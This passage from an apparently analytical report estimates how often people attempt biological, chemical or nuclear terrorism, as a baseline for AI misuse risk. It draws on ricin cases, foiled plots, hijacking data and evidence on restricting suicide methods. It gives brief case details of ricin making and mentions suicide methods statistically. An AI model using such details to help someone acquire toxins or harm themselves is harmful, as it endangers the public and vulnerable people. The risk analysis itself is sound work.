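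|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0008 to 0.19 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.008 to 0.24 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.61 | 4 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.2 | 2 |

Whether the record is too thin therefore depends on the kind of attack, and the kinds that matter most have the fewest cases. START's database has 13 individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin, which is enough to fix the rate of such recorded cases to within a factor of about three. Hadshar's count of organisations that might have wanted a pandemic weapon ranges from one to seven over 55 years. Allowing for both chance and the doubtful cases, the rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 26 per cent a year, a range of more than 500-fold.

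These intervals are also too narrow if the events are linked, as al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombings were. The model's other assumption, that the rate is constant, fails if the events become more or less frequent over time.

Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones is one way to get more data. *Rare Events* (2009), a report for the US Department of Defense by JASON, a group of independent scientists, gives an example using 9,101 fatal terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. Attacks that killed at least ten times as many people were about 24 times rarer. If that pattern holds for the very largest attacks, there was a 23 per cent chance of at least one attack in the period as deadly as the one on New York in 2001, and a 7 per cent chance of another in the following decade. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) also uses the record of smaller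 attacks to make a forecast.

JASON distrusted its own figure because a terrorist with a nuclear weapon might kill far more people than any pattern in attacks with bombs and guns would predict, and the data contain no such attack. Seismologists extrapolate from small earthquakes in the same way, but they also have maps of faults and some understanding of the physics. JASON concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts unprecedented events, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model.

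### Attackers who choose and learn

The US Department of Homeland Security produced its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. In the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), reviewers from the US National Academies found that mathematical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support. They also objected that the assessment failed to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who, unlike earthquakes, can study the defences against them. In the Department of Homeland Security's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, officials promised to address credible and substantiated criticisms, but the department itself would decide which criticisms met that standard.

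Defenders of the department's approach argued that a probability always depends on what the analyst knows, for terrorism as much as for floods. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that the chance of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail, so he carries out the third. If he instead trusts the ranking and picks the top attack, the ranking turns out to be right.

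In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker hasn't seen the analysis and can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of working and plan B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked and nobody had prepared for it. The defender can cut B's toll to 100,000 and ignore A, or cut both tolls to 200,000. The attacker may do some research before he chooses, which makes it less obvious that the defender should concentrate on B. The table shows the expected deaths calculated from their figures, assuming that the attacker picks A if he learns that both plans would work.

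| What the attacker can find out first | Defend against B only | Protect against both |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to change his choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out is safer protecting against both attacks, because the worst result is then 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend decisions of this kind, which limit the worst outcome without assigning a single probability to each attack. In the last row, the attacker also has a 28 per cent chance of learning that neither plan would work and giving up, so N depends on what attackers can learn.

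A large record of attacks can also mislead. In another invented example, the defender has data on 2,111 attacks, in which type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B only 11 per cent. But elite attackers made almost all of their attempts with A, succeeding in 50 per cent of those and in 10 of their 11 attempts with B. Ordinary attackers succeeded 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. Both groups do better with B, so a defender who blocks A and pushes them towards B will roughly double each group's success rate. In a rejoinder to critics, Brown and Cox write that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts don't.

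Most of these examples are about how a committed attacker picks a plan. An estimate of N also depends on how many people become attackers, and that number can be fairly steady even though each one makes choices. Murderers also choose and learn, yet analysts can forecast next year's homicides reasonably well because the total reflects thousands of separate decisions. The decisions of a handful of organisations won't average out in this way, so the objection is stronger for groups such as Aum Shinrikyo than for lone attackers in a large population.

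Estimating the number of attempts (N) and the chance that each succeeds (P) separately can also mislead. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until his chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker makes fewer attempts, but each is more likely to succeed, so an analyst who took N from impatient attackers and P from patient ones would overstate the risk.

### Two answers on nuclear terrorism

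Careful people can reach very different estimates when no events constrain them. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Bunn multiplied the number of groups that might plausibly seek a nuclear weapon by their yearly chance of trying and by the chance of completing the later steps. According to BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, his numerical example starts with two groups, each with a 30 per cent chance a year of an acquisition attempt, which gives an expected 0.6 attempts a year. The result is a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years and an expected loss of $1.17 trillion. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called the calculation plausible and gave the yearly risk as just over 3 per cent, which implies that about one attempt in 18 succeeds.

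Mueller also multiplied the probabilities of successive steps. He counted 20 obstacles between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion, and pointed out that a group with an even chance of overcoming each one would get past them all about once in a million tries. If Bunn's two groups faced those odds, we should expect an attack roughly every 1.7 million years.

The two estimates of a group's chance of success differ by a factor of more than 50,000, but a modest change in one input would close the gap. If a group had an 87 per cent chance of passing each of Mueller's obstacles, instead of 50 per cent, it would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, which is close to Bunn's figure. Nobody has the data to tell 50 per cent from 87. The 20 years without an attack after Bunn published only double the odds in Mueller's favour, because Bunn's rate gave an even chance of that outcome and Mueller's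 made it almost certain.

Bunn reports that informed observers had put the risk anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent a decade. He defends his model as a way to make assumptions explicit and compare policies, and doesn't claim that it can remove this uncertainty.

### Why state a rate at all

Anterola and colleagues find that baselines for AI misuse differ in kind between cyberattacks and biological attacks. An analyst of cyberattacks can estimate how often intruders get past a particular step and correct the estimate with breach reports. The biological baseline is "fundamentally counterfactual", because the analyst has to estimate how well a hypothetical novice would have done. Expert panels can refine that estimate, but nobody can check it against attacks that never happened.

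The contrast between the cyber and biological records is real but a little overstated. The paper's cyber model begins with a rough estimate of total yearly damage, and its attack numbers, success rates and losses were chosen to add up to that estimate, so they aren't independent observations. The paper's description of biological attempts as "effectively zero" refers only to sophisticated modern ones. The databases contain many cruder attempts, and a true rate of 1 or 2 per cent a year for sophisticated attempts could easily have looked like zero over the past few decades.

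Righetti gives the usual reply to this scepticism, that an explicit guess is better than an unstated one. A company that releases a capable AI system without safeguards is already acting as though very few people would misuse it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) accepts that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to produce a very broad range and no clear line, but still calls it "doubly important" that AI developers make them. It recommends "good, not perfect" danger limits with a margin of safety.

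However, a stated range may be too wide to guide a decision. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) quotes an analysis in which the high end of one range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the low end. The analysis recommends looking for conclusions that hold whatever the exact value. Readers may also take a rough number at face value, as most writers who cited Lugar's survey did.

### Near misses, scenarios and break-even rates

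For bioterrorism, JASON suggested collecting data on a "middle ground" of hoaxes, statements of intent and purchases of restricted materials, and testing whether they correlate with failed and small attacks. This resembles industrial safety practice, where managers try to prevent disasters by reducing minor accidents. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) takes a similar approach to wars that might start by mistake. It models false alarms with Poisson processes and fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that must combine to cause a disaster.

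Counting near misses gives a firmer estimate of how often people start plots, but the chance that they go further may remain unclear. If two of ten known plots led to an attempted release, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from 3 to 56 per cent. Anterola and colleagues give the same interval for an AI system that completed two of ten simulated attacks on a computer network. Researchers can run that test another hundred times to narrow the interval, but for plots they have only the known cases. JASON adds that groups may hide their activity or exaggerate it, as Iraq did under Saddam Hussein.

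Scenario methods are meant for attacks without precedent. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. A US government programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from specific attacks. Its 2024 scenario was a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. But the insurers had to assume that the bomb went off, so their answers help estimate h but not N. Underwriters who also had to supply a probability would have no more past attacks to learn from than anyone else. The main advantage of the scenario method may be that writing a detailed story exposes implausible steps.

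Break-even analysis avoids estimating N directly. The analyst works out how many attempts there would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. If the safeguard costs C a year and prevents a share q of successful attacks, the break-even number of attempts a year is

N* = C / (q × P × h)

Bunn's figures imply a loss of about $4 trillion per nuclear attack. Suppose that better protection for weapons material would cost $1 billion a year and prevent a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It would pay for itself if more than one attack every thousand years would otherwise succeed. With Bunn's one-in-18 chance of success, that takes only one attempt every 56 years. He assumed 0.6 attempts a year, so the safeguard would be worthwhile even if his estimate were 30 times too high. With Mueller's one-in-a-million chance, it would take about a thousand attempts a year, far more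 than anyone believes occur. Better data on N would therefore hardly affect this decision, which depends on P.

The assumed share of a quarter doesn't account for attackers who would switch to another weapon, so the true break-even number could be higher. The analyst also has to judge whether the real rate is above or below it, and experience alone won't show that for a long time. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without a nuclear terrorist attack to establish, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one attack per thousand years.

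## Attempts that were foiled, abandoned or never noticed

A rate based on recorded cases is too low if most attempts are never recorded. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of ricin cases in the United States is more than 30 times the number on public record. START's event database lists about 0.4 people a year who sought a biological agent other than a toxin. If the database misses the same share of these people, the true rate would be about 12 a year.

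Attempts can be missing from the record because police stop a plot without publicising it, a plotter gives up, or people mistake an attack for a natural outbreak. The implications for AI risk depend on which of these happened.

### Plots that police stopped

European governments report foiled terrorist plots, as well as completed attacks, to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and three failed. There were therefore about twice as many attempts as completed attacks.

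The multiplier differs a great deal between ideologies, as Europol's totals for 2023 to 2025 show.

| Ideology | Completed | Failed | Foiled | Attempts per completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist | 20 | 0 | 42 | 3.1 |
| Right-wing | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 51 | 13 | 1 | 1.3 |

Left-wing attackers mostly damaged buildings and vehicles, which takes little preparation that police could notice. Police may also watch jihadists more closely.

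The count also depends on the country. In 2025 France reported 11 foiled attacks and three completed ones, while Germany reported four completed attacks and none foiled. Yet German police arrested a man that April on suspicion of preparing a serious act of violence, after he allegedly trained with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Each country applies its own legal definitions, so Germany may leave out plots that France would include. Across the EU, police arrested 66 people on suspicion of preparing an attack, more than three for every foiled attack. Some plots had several members, but others may not have been counted as foiled attacks.

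Even completed attacks can enter the statistics late. The 70 separatist attacks Europol counted for 2023 include 26 from the two previous years, because France reported three years of attacks at once.

None of the 2025 attacks for which Europol gives a method involved a CBRN weapon, so the multipliers come from stabbings, bombs and arson. A project to make a virus, by contrast, would give police months to notice something. Applying the multipliers to START's event database would also count some plots twice, because the database already includes plots that never led to an attack. It lacks plots that police did not make public, and there may be many in the United States. State and local police there have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have dealt with themselves, according to a 2022 FBI and Department of Homeland Security report quoted by Righetti.

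### Attempts that a sting creates

Some foiled plots would not have existed without the police. In a sting, an undercover officer or an informant poses as an accomplice or supplier, and often offers the weapon. Without the sting, the suspect might have attacked anyway or might never have done more than talk, and nobody can observe which. If police foil 20 plots in a year, ten through stings, and only four of those ten suspects would otherwise have acted, the number of genuine attempts is 14.

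An alleged plot to black out Baltimore shows how hard it is to decide whether a plot involving an informant counts as an attempt. According to The New Republic's *Neo-Nazi Leader and Accomplice Arrested for Plot to "Completely Destroy" Baltimore*, Sarah Clendaniel had tried and failed to get a rifle before she asked an FBI informant to buy her one so that she could shoot at electrical substations. Her accomplice, the neo-Nazi Brandon Russell, had allegedly been urging the informant to attack infrastructure. Clendaniel's request makes the plot look dependent on the informant, but her earlier search and Russell's urging point the other way. One reasonable rule is to count only the steps that suspects took without help from the police. Clendaniel's earlier search would then count as an attempt, provided she wanted the rifle for the same purpose.

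What suspects do later is also evidence, though not very strong. In 2012 Brandon Baxter and several other men tried to blow up a bridge in Ohio with fake explosives that an undercover FBI employee had sold them. Baxter left prison in 2020. In September 2026 police went to his apartment building after a neighbour reported gunshots, and he confronted them with a machete. At the hospital, he said he had been making ricin in his refrigerator, according to News 5 Cleveland's *New details uncovered in deadly biological weapon case*, and the material tested positive. Prosecutors have charged him with possessing a biological toxin. Steven Dettelbach, who oversaw the 2012 prosecution, told the same station in *Former US Attorney 'not surprised' by East Cleveland man's ricin arrest* that Baxter should not have been free so soon. If the charges are true, the sting caught someone who was still dangerous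 14 years later. But he had spent more than eight of those years in prison, which may have changed him, and he apparently said he was consuming the ricin himself.

Stings are also a crude experiment in what people do when someone supplies what they lack, as an AI adviser might. They can't be used to estimate a rate for the general population, because informants approach people who have already attracted attention and may encourage them as well as equip them.

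### How ricin cases come to light

Police had never heard of Baxter before the standoff, and other ricin cases have also come to light by chance. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) describes how Jeff Levenderis of Ohio made ricin and kept it in a coffee can for ten years, until it was found in his foreclosed home in 2011. It also describes how Roger Von Bergendorff's ricin turned up in a Las Vegas hotel room in 2008, eight days after he had gone to hospital with breathing problems.

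Steven Ekberg boasted about his ricin to someone who told the authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ricin Found at Man's Home, FBI Says*. Jason Clampit of Arkansas was sentenced to eight years in prison after an anonymous caller reported that he was making ricin and might have poisoned a relative, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Winslow Man Sentenced to 8 years in Federal Prison*. In text messages quoted by 5NEWS, Clampit wrote that he hadn't "done extractions in a long time", so he may have made several earlier batches that never led to a conviction. A Virginia militia expelled Russell Vane over his loose talk about explosives and wondered whether he was a government informant. A news site reported the expulsion, and the FBI then found traces of ricin in his laundry room (WTVR, 2024).

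Most of these men talked, fell ill or lost control of their homes. Someone who kept quiet and handled the poison carefully would have left police much less to find. Righetti cites three studies of how often lone attackers reveal their plans. Two found that roughly a quarter or fewer disclosed details, while the third found that 76 per cent leaked something. If only a quarter talk, and police learn only about those who do, there are four times as many attackers as the record shows.

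In another study he cites, the average time between a lone attacker's first preparations and his arrest was 1,900 days. If one person started preparing each year and each was arrested 1,900 days later, about five would be at work undetected at any moment. The study could include only people who were eventually arrested.

Making ricin requires few purchases that stand out. In 2018, police in Cologne arrested a man who had bought 1,000 castor-bean seeds online and an electric coffee grinder, and had apparently made a small amount of ricin (Racke 2018).

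Public accounts can also exaggerate. In January 2003 British police arrested seven people over an alleged plan to use ricin on the London Underground. Within two days, government scientists were sure that none of the seized items had any trace of ricin, but the public did not learn this until 2005. A court convicted one man of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives, so an analyst might still count the case as an attempt, but not as a success in making ricin.

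### Eight cases, or ten a year

Righetti counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that the true figure was above ten a year, which gives his factor of more than 30.

Eight is too low even if only public cases count. Five of the cases described above became public before his report: Ekberg, Von Bergendorff, Levenderis, Clampit and Vane. Someone who has never been identified mailed ricin to the White House in 2003. In 2005 an Arizona man tried to extract ricin from castor oil, which doesn't work, and said he wanted protection from drug dealers. In 2013 mail screeners caught letters containing ricin addressed to President Obama and a senator. In 2018 prosecutors charged a 21-year-old accused of producing ricin, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Little Rock Man Indicted After Producing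 Deadly Toxin Ricin*. Pascale Ferrier mailed ricin to President Trump and to police officials in Texas in 2020, as the department describes in *Foreign National Sentenced to Over 21 Years for Mailing Ricin to President*. That makes at least ten cases, or 0.4 a year.

Tin and colleagues found more ricin events in START's database, 51 worldwide between 1990 and 2020. If a third of them were American, the US rate was about 0.55 a year. With these higher public counts, the specialists' figure implies an undercount by a factor of roughly 20 instead of more than 30.

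A bigger problem is that the specialists estimated an "intention rate", whereas most public cases involve someone who had at least started to make the poison. If ten people form the intention for every one who buys castor beans, a 20-fold gap shrinks to twofold. The specialists may know of police cases that never became public, but nobody outside government can check. Righetti suggests that agencies with access to private information could do more to reduce the uncertainty.

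### People who gave up

Trials sometimes document plans that the plotters did not carry out. In 2023 two men planned to shoot police officers and others in Stockholm. One of them had joined the Islamic State's Afghan branch and received orders to attack in Europe. They went to Czechia to buy guns but couldn't get any, and the attack never took place. Europol, which summarises the German judgment against one of the men, also reports that jihadists in Europe continued to discuss complex attacks but lacked the experience or contacts to carry them out.

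The captured memo in which al-Qaeda told members to use whatever was available also suggests that people set aside plans they find too difficult. Righetti writes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State avoided contagious agents partly because of the difficulty and the danger to their own side. But a group can return to an idea it once doubted. Al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of attacking with several aircraft because of the plan's "scale and complexity", according to the official commission on the 2001 attacks, quoted by Righetti.

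Why people stop matters more to an estimate of AI risk than how many stop. Suppose 100 people a year think seriously about starting an epidemic. Forty lose interest or change their minds, 30 decide to use a gun instead, and 30 conclude that they could never make a virus. An AI system that taught laboratory skills would mainly affect the last 30. If none of the 100 did anything that police could detect, the databases would look the same whether 30 people gave up for lack of skill or none did.

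Of the 30, AI could add to N the people who never took a real step, but for those who had already tried, it would raise only P. An analyst who has already included people who gave up in N shouldn't count them again as new attackers created by AI.

Righetti assumes that of every 100 people who put in a month of effort, 32 reach three months. If those who stop sooner leave no trace, there were about three times as many attempts as the record shows, and more if anyone kept going in secret.

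### Attacks and laboratories that nobody recognised

The best-known attack to pass for a natural outbreak is the Rajneeshee commune's 1984 attack in The Dalles, Oregon. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports that 751 people fell ill in two waves. The first, from 9 to 18 September, affected at least 88 people, and the second, which lasted until 10 October, at least 586.

Investigators traced most of the infections to ten of the town's 36 restaurants. The salmonella from all ten had the same plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, and a trait found in only 2 per cent of comparable strains, which pointed to a single origin. One bad delivery could have explained the matching bacteria, but not why the contaminated food varied between restaurants and included blue cheese dressing, lettuce and potato salad.

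Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers for the illnesses the Rajneeshees caused by contaminating salad bars. The attack was discovered about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his aides and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. If he had kept quiet, it might still be counted as an outbreak of food poisoning. A single contaminated salad bar would probably have attracted little attention, and Aum Shinrikyo's release of anthrax from a Tokyo roof went unrecognised. But the Rajneeshees seem to have wanted to keep voters at home during a county election, so their attack is weak evidence about how many people want to cause mass death.

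Laboratories can also go unnoticed. Righetti notes that officials in Reedley, California, discovered an illegal biological laboratory through a violation of building regulations, without knowing beforehand what it was. Nobody has shown that its operators were making weapons, so the case does not add to the count of attempts, but it suggests that police might not notice an attacker's laboratory either.

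### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake without seeing them all. They catch some, mark them and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Epidemiologists apply the same method, called capture–recapture, to overlapping lists of patients. If one list has n₁ cases, the other has n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

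n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose police files contain 40 ricin cases, press reports contain 30, and 20 cases appear in both. The police have two-thirds of the cases that the press found, so they presumably have two-thirds of all cases, which makes 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different cases, so about ten are missing from both.

This works only if a case on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other, and if all cases are about equally easy to find, but neither is true here. Reporters learn of many cases from arrests and court papers, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low. If police deliberately keep some cases from the press, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. Comparing START's database with a public list of ricin incidents would mostly measure how thoroughly each list's compilers had searched the same news reports.

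People who leave no trace are a worse problem. If the true total in the example is 200, but 140 of those people worked alone and told nobody, only the other 60 could appear on either list, and the formula still gives 60.

With so few cases, chance also affects the estimate. If one list has eight cases and the other has six, the estimated total is 12 if four cases appear on both lists, but 48 if only one does.

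The lists must also count the same thing. Investigators believe one person sent more than 700 letters containing powder to American officials and others in 2024 and 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026). The powders tested so far were yeast or flour. These letters would add more than 700 entries to a list of incidents, one to a list of senders, and none to a list of attempts to cause serious harm.

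### From ricin to contagious viruses

The undercount for ricin may not apply to a virus that could start an epidemic. Someone can make ricin at home with simple equipment, whereas building a virus takes months, specialised equipment and usually an order for DNA. Suppliers and neighbours therefore have more chances to become suspicious, which should make the undercount smaller for people who persist. But Righetti's interviewees described DNA screening as limited and laboratory oversight as weak, and much of the equipment is sold online. More people would also give up early because the work is difficult, before there was anything to notice.

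For the main-text rates in Righetti's model to be right, the record would have to undercount attempts by a factor of more than six, even if every recorded person wanted an epidemic. If only one in ten did, the factor would have to be about 65. Neither Europol's foiled plots nor the ricin cases support an undercount that large, unless most people who merely form an intention count as having made an attempt.

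N and P must cover the same attempts, so an analyst who raises N usually has to lower P. Suppose the record shows one attempt a year, with a 10 per cent chance of success, and the analyst then learns of 29 more a year, all of which fail. The average chance of success falls to 0.33 per cent, so the expected number of successes is still one every ten years.

The hidden failures matter much more if AI can help attackers. If an AI system gave all 30 people a 10 per cent chance of success, an average of three a year would succeed. Without the hidden 29, the system would make no difference, because the one known attacker already had a 10 per cent chance. This assumes that the 29 failed because they lacked skill. If most failed because police stopped them, laboratory advice from AI would add far fewer successes.

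## Whether easier weapons create new attackers

Nobody knows whether an easier weapon would prompt attacks by people who would otherwise never have tried. The number of would-be killers may be roughly fixed, so that a new method only changes what they use. Or many people may have some wish to do harm but act on it only when a method looks easy enough. Criminologists have argued about this for decades, and most of their evidence comes from cases where a government took a method away.

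### Opportunity and displacement

Opportunity theory explains crime by people's chances to commit it as well as by their character or upbringing. The criminologist Marcus Felson argued that a crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and no one to protect the target. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of likely offenders stays the same. The criminologist Ronald Clarke concluded that better locks and screens can prevent crimes without reforming offenders.

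Critics reply that blocked offenders move on to other targets, which criminologists call displacement. If every thief who found one car locked stole another instead, locks would protect the owners who use them but leave the number of thefts unchanged.

N can also rise through displacement, when existing attackers switch to a weapon that has become easier. Suppose 100 people a year attack strangers with guns and one tries to make a virus. If AI leads two of the gunmen to try a virus instead, attempts to make a virus triple while the total number of attackers stays the same. An estimate of epidemic risk has to include people who switch weapons as well as people who are new to violence.

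### Suicide when a method disappears

The clearest evidence on whether people switch methods when one is removed comes from suicide, a deeply motivated act that governments count carefully. In 1963, carbon monoxide in the domestic gas supply accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed it, and by 1975 almost nobody died this way. Over the same period, total annual suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while they rose in most other European countries (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988, *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*).

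These figures imply that about 2,290 people killed themselves with gas in 1963, and that suicides by other methods had risen by only about 265 by 1975. If all of that rise came from people who would once have used gas, roughly one in nine switched methods. Clarke and Mayhew wrote that this was the clearest demonstration yet that blocking one method need not lead people to use another, even for an act as deeply motivated as suicide.

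Some of the 265 may not have switched. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by other methods from 1955 to 1980, and unemployment was rising in the 1960s. But removing carbon monoxide from domestic gas seemed to have less effect in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew's *Crime as Opportunity* concluded that other kinds of suicide happened to rise there at the same time and hid the benefit. That may be right, but switching would also produce a rise in other methods, and national totals can't easily separate the two explanations.

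The British figures also count deaths, which depend on N multiplied by P. If people switched to a less lethal method and survived, deaths would fall even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

#### Attempts and deaths in Sri Lanka

Hospital records from Sri Lanka help distinguish suicide attempts from deaths. The government phased out three highly toxic pesticides between 2008 and 2011. The suicide rate then fell from 18.3 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 14.3 in 2015, as Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) report in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected from the earlier trend. Suicides by other methods were higher than expected, by 394 according to the paper's results table but by 645 according to its text. The lower figure fits better with the paper's separate estimate of 495 fewer suicides overall, and suggests that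 the increase in other methods offset about two-fifths of the fall in pesticide suicides.

*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. After Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, the share of patients who had taken pesticides fell by 18 per cent, allowing for earlier trends, and the proportion of these pesticide patients who died fell by 67 per cent. The share who had taken medicines rose from 23 to 46 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether the total number of people poisoning themselves had changed, because the hospitals collected data over different periods and served populations of unknown size.

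The drop in lethality is large enough on its own to explain the fall in pesticide deaths. The pattern looks similar for 1995 to 2005, when Sri Lanka's suicide rate halved but *Prospective policy analysis* reports that self-poisoning remained a considerable burden. The pesticide bans probably saved lives mostly by lowering P, and may have had little effect on N.

#### Small obstacles

Small obstacles can also prevent suicides. After the Israeli army stopped soldiers from taking their rifles home at weekends, suicides with firearms fell by 70 per cent and suicides overall by 40 per cent, according to *The Airman's Edge Project*, which describes a prevention programme for the US Air Force. How many people switched to another method depends on the share of suicides that involved firearms before the change. If it was 57 per cent, the figures would mean that nobody switched, but if it was 80 per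 cent, between a quarter and a third of the people who would otherwise have used a firearm and no longer did must have switched.

*A military suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Force* (Shelef, Laur and colleagues, 2015) describes a wider programme that included psychological education and supervision, so the rifle rule may not explain all of the fall in suicides. But a British measure that caused very little inconvenience also worked. In 1998 the government limited the number of painkillers in a packet. Although anyone determined enough could have bought a second packet elsewhere, deaths from overdoses of those drugs fell by 22 per cent in the following year, according to *The Prevention of Suicide in Older Military Veterans*.

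### Hijackers and metal detectors

Aircraft hijacking resembles terrorism more than suicide does, because many hijackers planned ahead and considered their chances. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) covers 1,101 attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003, and analyses 826 of them from before 1986. Attempts on flights from American airports peaked at 39 in 1969 and fell to two in 1973.

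Three measures took effect in January and February of 1973. American airports installed metal detectors, the government required police officers at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. Dugan and colleagues used a model of how soon each attempt follows the last one. It implies that the rate of attempts on flights from the United States fell by about 80 per cent after these measures, allowing for earlier policies and the general trend. A hijacker's chance of success fell from 30 to 5 per cent. (Success meant reaching the destination, or escaping by parachute, without immediate arrest or death.)

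Would-be hijackers also seem to have noticed when others succeeded. In November 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline and parachuted away, and a series of similar hijackings followed. Robert Holden studied American hijackings from 1968 to 1972 and found, according to Dugan and colleagues, that each successful hijacking for money led to an average of two more attempts, typically within about six weeks, while failed ones led to none.

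#### Did terrorists stop or switch?

Dugan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the 1973 measures on hijacking attempts by terrorists, who made only 123 of the attempts in the data. This is weak evidence that terrorists ignore their odds of success. The estimated fall was still 47 per cent for terrorists, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the measures first applied.

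*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack when governments introduced new security measures. It uses quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its model relates the number of each type of attack to recent numbers of every type, and tests whether the pattern shifted after each measure. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. Fortifying embassies likewise led to fewer sieges in the long run and more assassinations. *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's research, reports that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, leaving the total number of terrorist incidents unchanged.

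Whether hijackers stopped or switched to another method seems to have depended on whether that method served the same purpose. Kidnapping someone would not get a hijacker to Cuba, but it could attract as much publicity as a hijacking. By the same reasoning, a terrorist who wants publicity may have little use for a virus, even if it becomes easier to make. The people Kaufman worries about want to kill everyone and have no ordinary weapon to switch from, so we can learn little about them from studies of hijackers.

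### Technologies that attackers took up

Metal detectors and pesticide bans made methods harder to use, whereas AI would make them easier. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment describes which new technologies violent extremists adopt. As Broekaert and Clarke summarise it in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, attackers tend to choose technologies that are cheap, easy to get and use, portable, easy to hide and sold ready-made. Adoption is also more likely when several new technologies reinforce one another.

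A rented truck meets nearly all of these conditions, but trucks had met them for decades before driving into crowds became a common form of terrorism in the 2010s. The idea spread, though trucks had become little easier to get. According to Broekaert and Clarke, the man behind the 2025 truck attack in New Orleans scouted the area with smart glasses and used a peer-to-peer rental service and an electric truck, perhaps because it was quiet. None of these newer products was essential to the attack, so we can learn little from them about whether he would have attacked without them.

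Small drones are a better example of a method that became easier. The Islamic State used them to drop explosives, to guide artillery and car bombs, and to film propaganda, and it built its drone programme without state help. But the group was already fighting a war, so the drones gave existing fighters another weapon. Their use doesn't show that anyone became a fighter because drones were available.

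Printed firearms fit the theory less well. A printer and a design file are easy to get, but making a reliable gun also takes practice. Broekaert and Clarke cite the researcher Brian Jackson's distinction between knowledge that can be written in a manual and the skill that comes from designing, printing and testing weapons. An engineered virus would be portable and easy to hide, but it isn't simple or sold ready-made. An AI adviser could make the work simpler, but someone would still have to do it.

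Adoption also takes time. Broekaert and Clarke describe a cycle in which early experiments often fail, attackers and manufacturers improve the technology, effective use then rises sharply, and governments respond with countermeasures. This is another reason not to conclude much from a few years with few attacks after a weapon becomes easier to make or use.

### Brief crises and long projects

Knipe and colleagues note that taking away a lethal method works best against impulsive acts, and most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive. Someone who can't reach a lethal method during a crisis may feel differently the next day. But people who have spent months building a weapon have already had many chances to reconsider, so if one method were blocked, more of them would probably switch to another than the suicide studies suggest.

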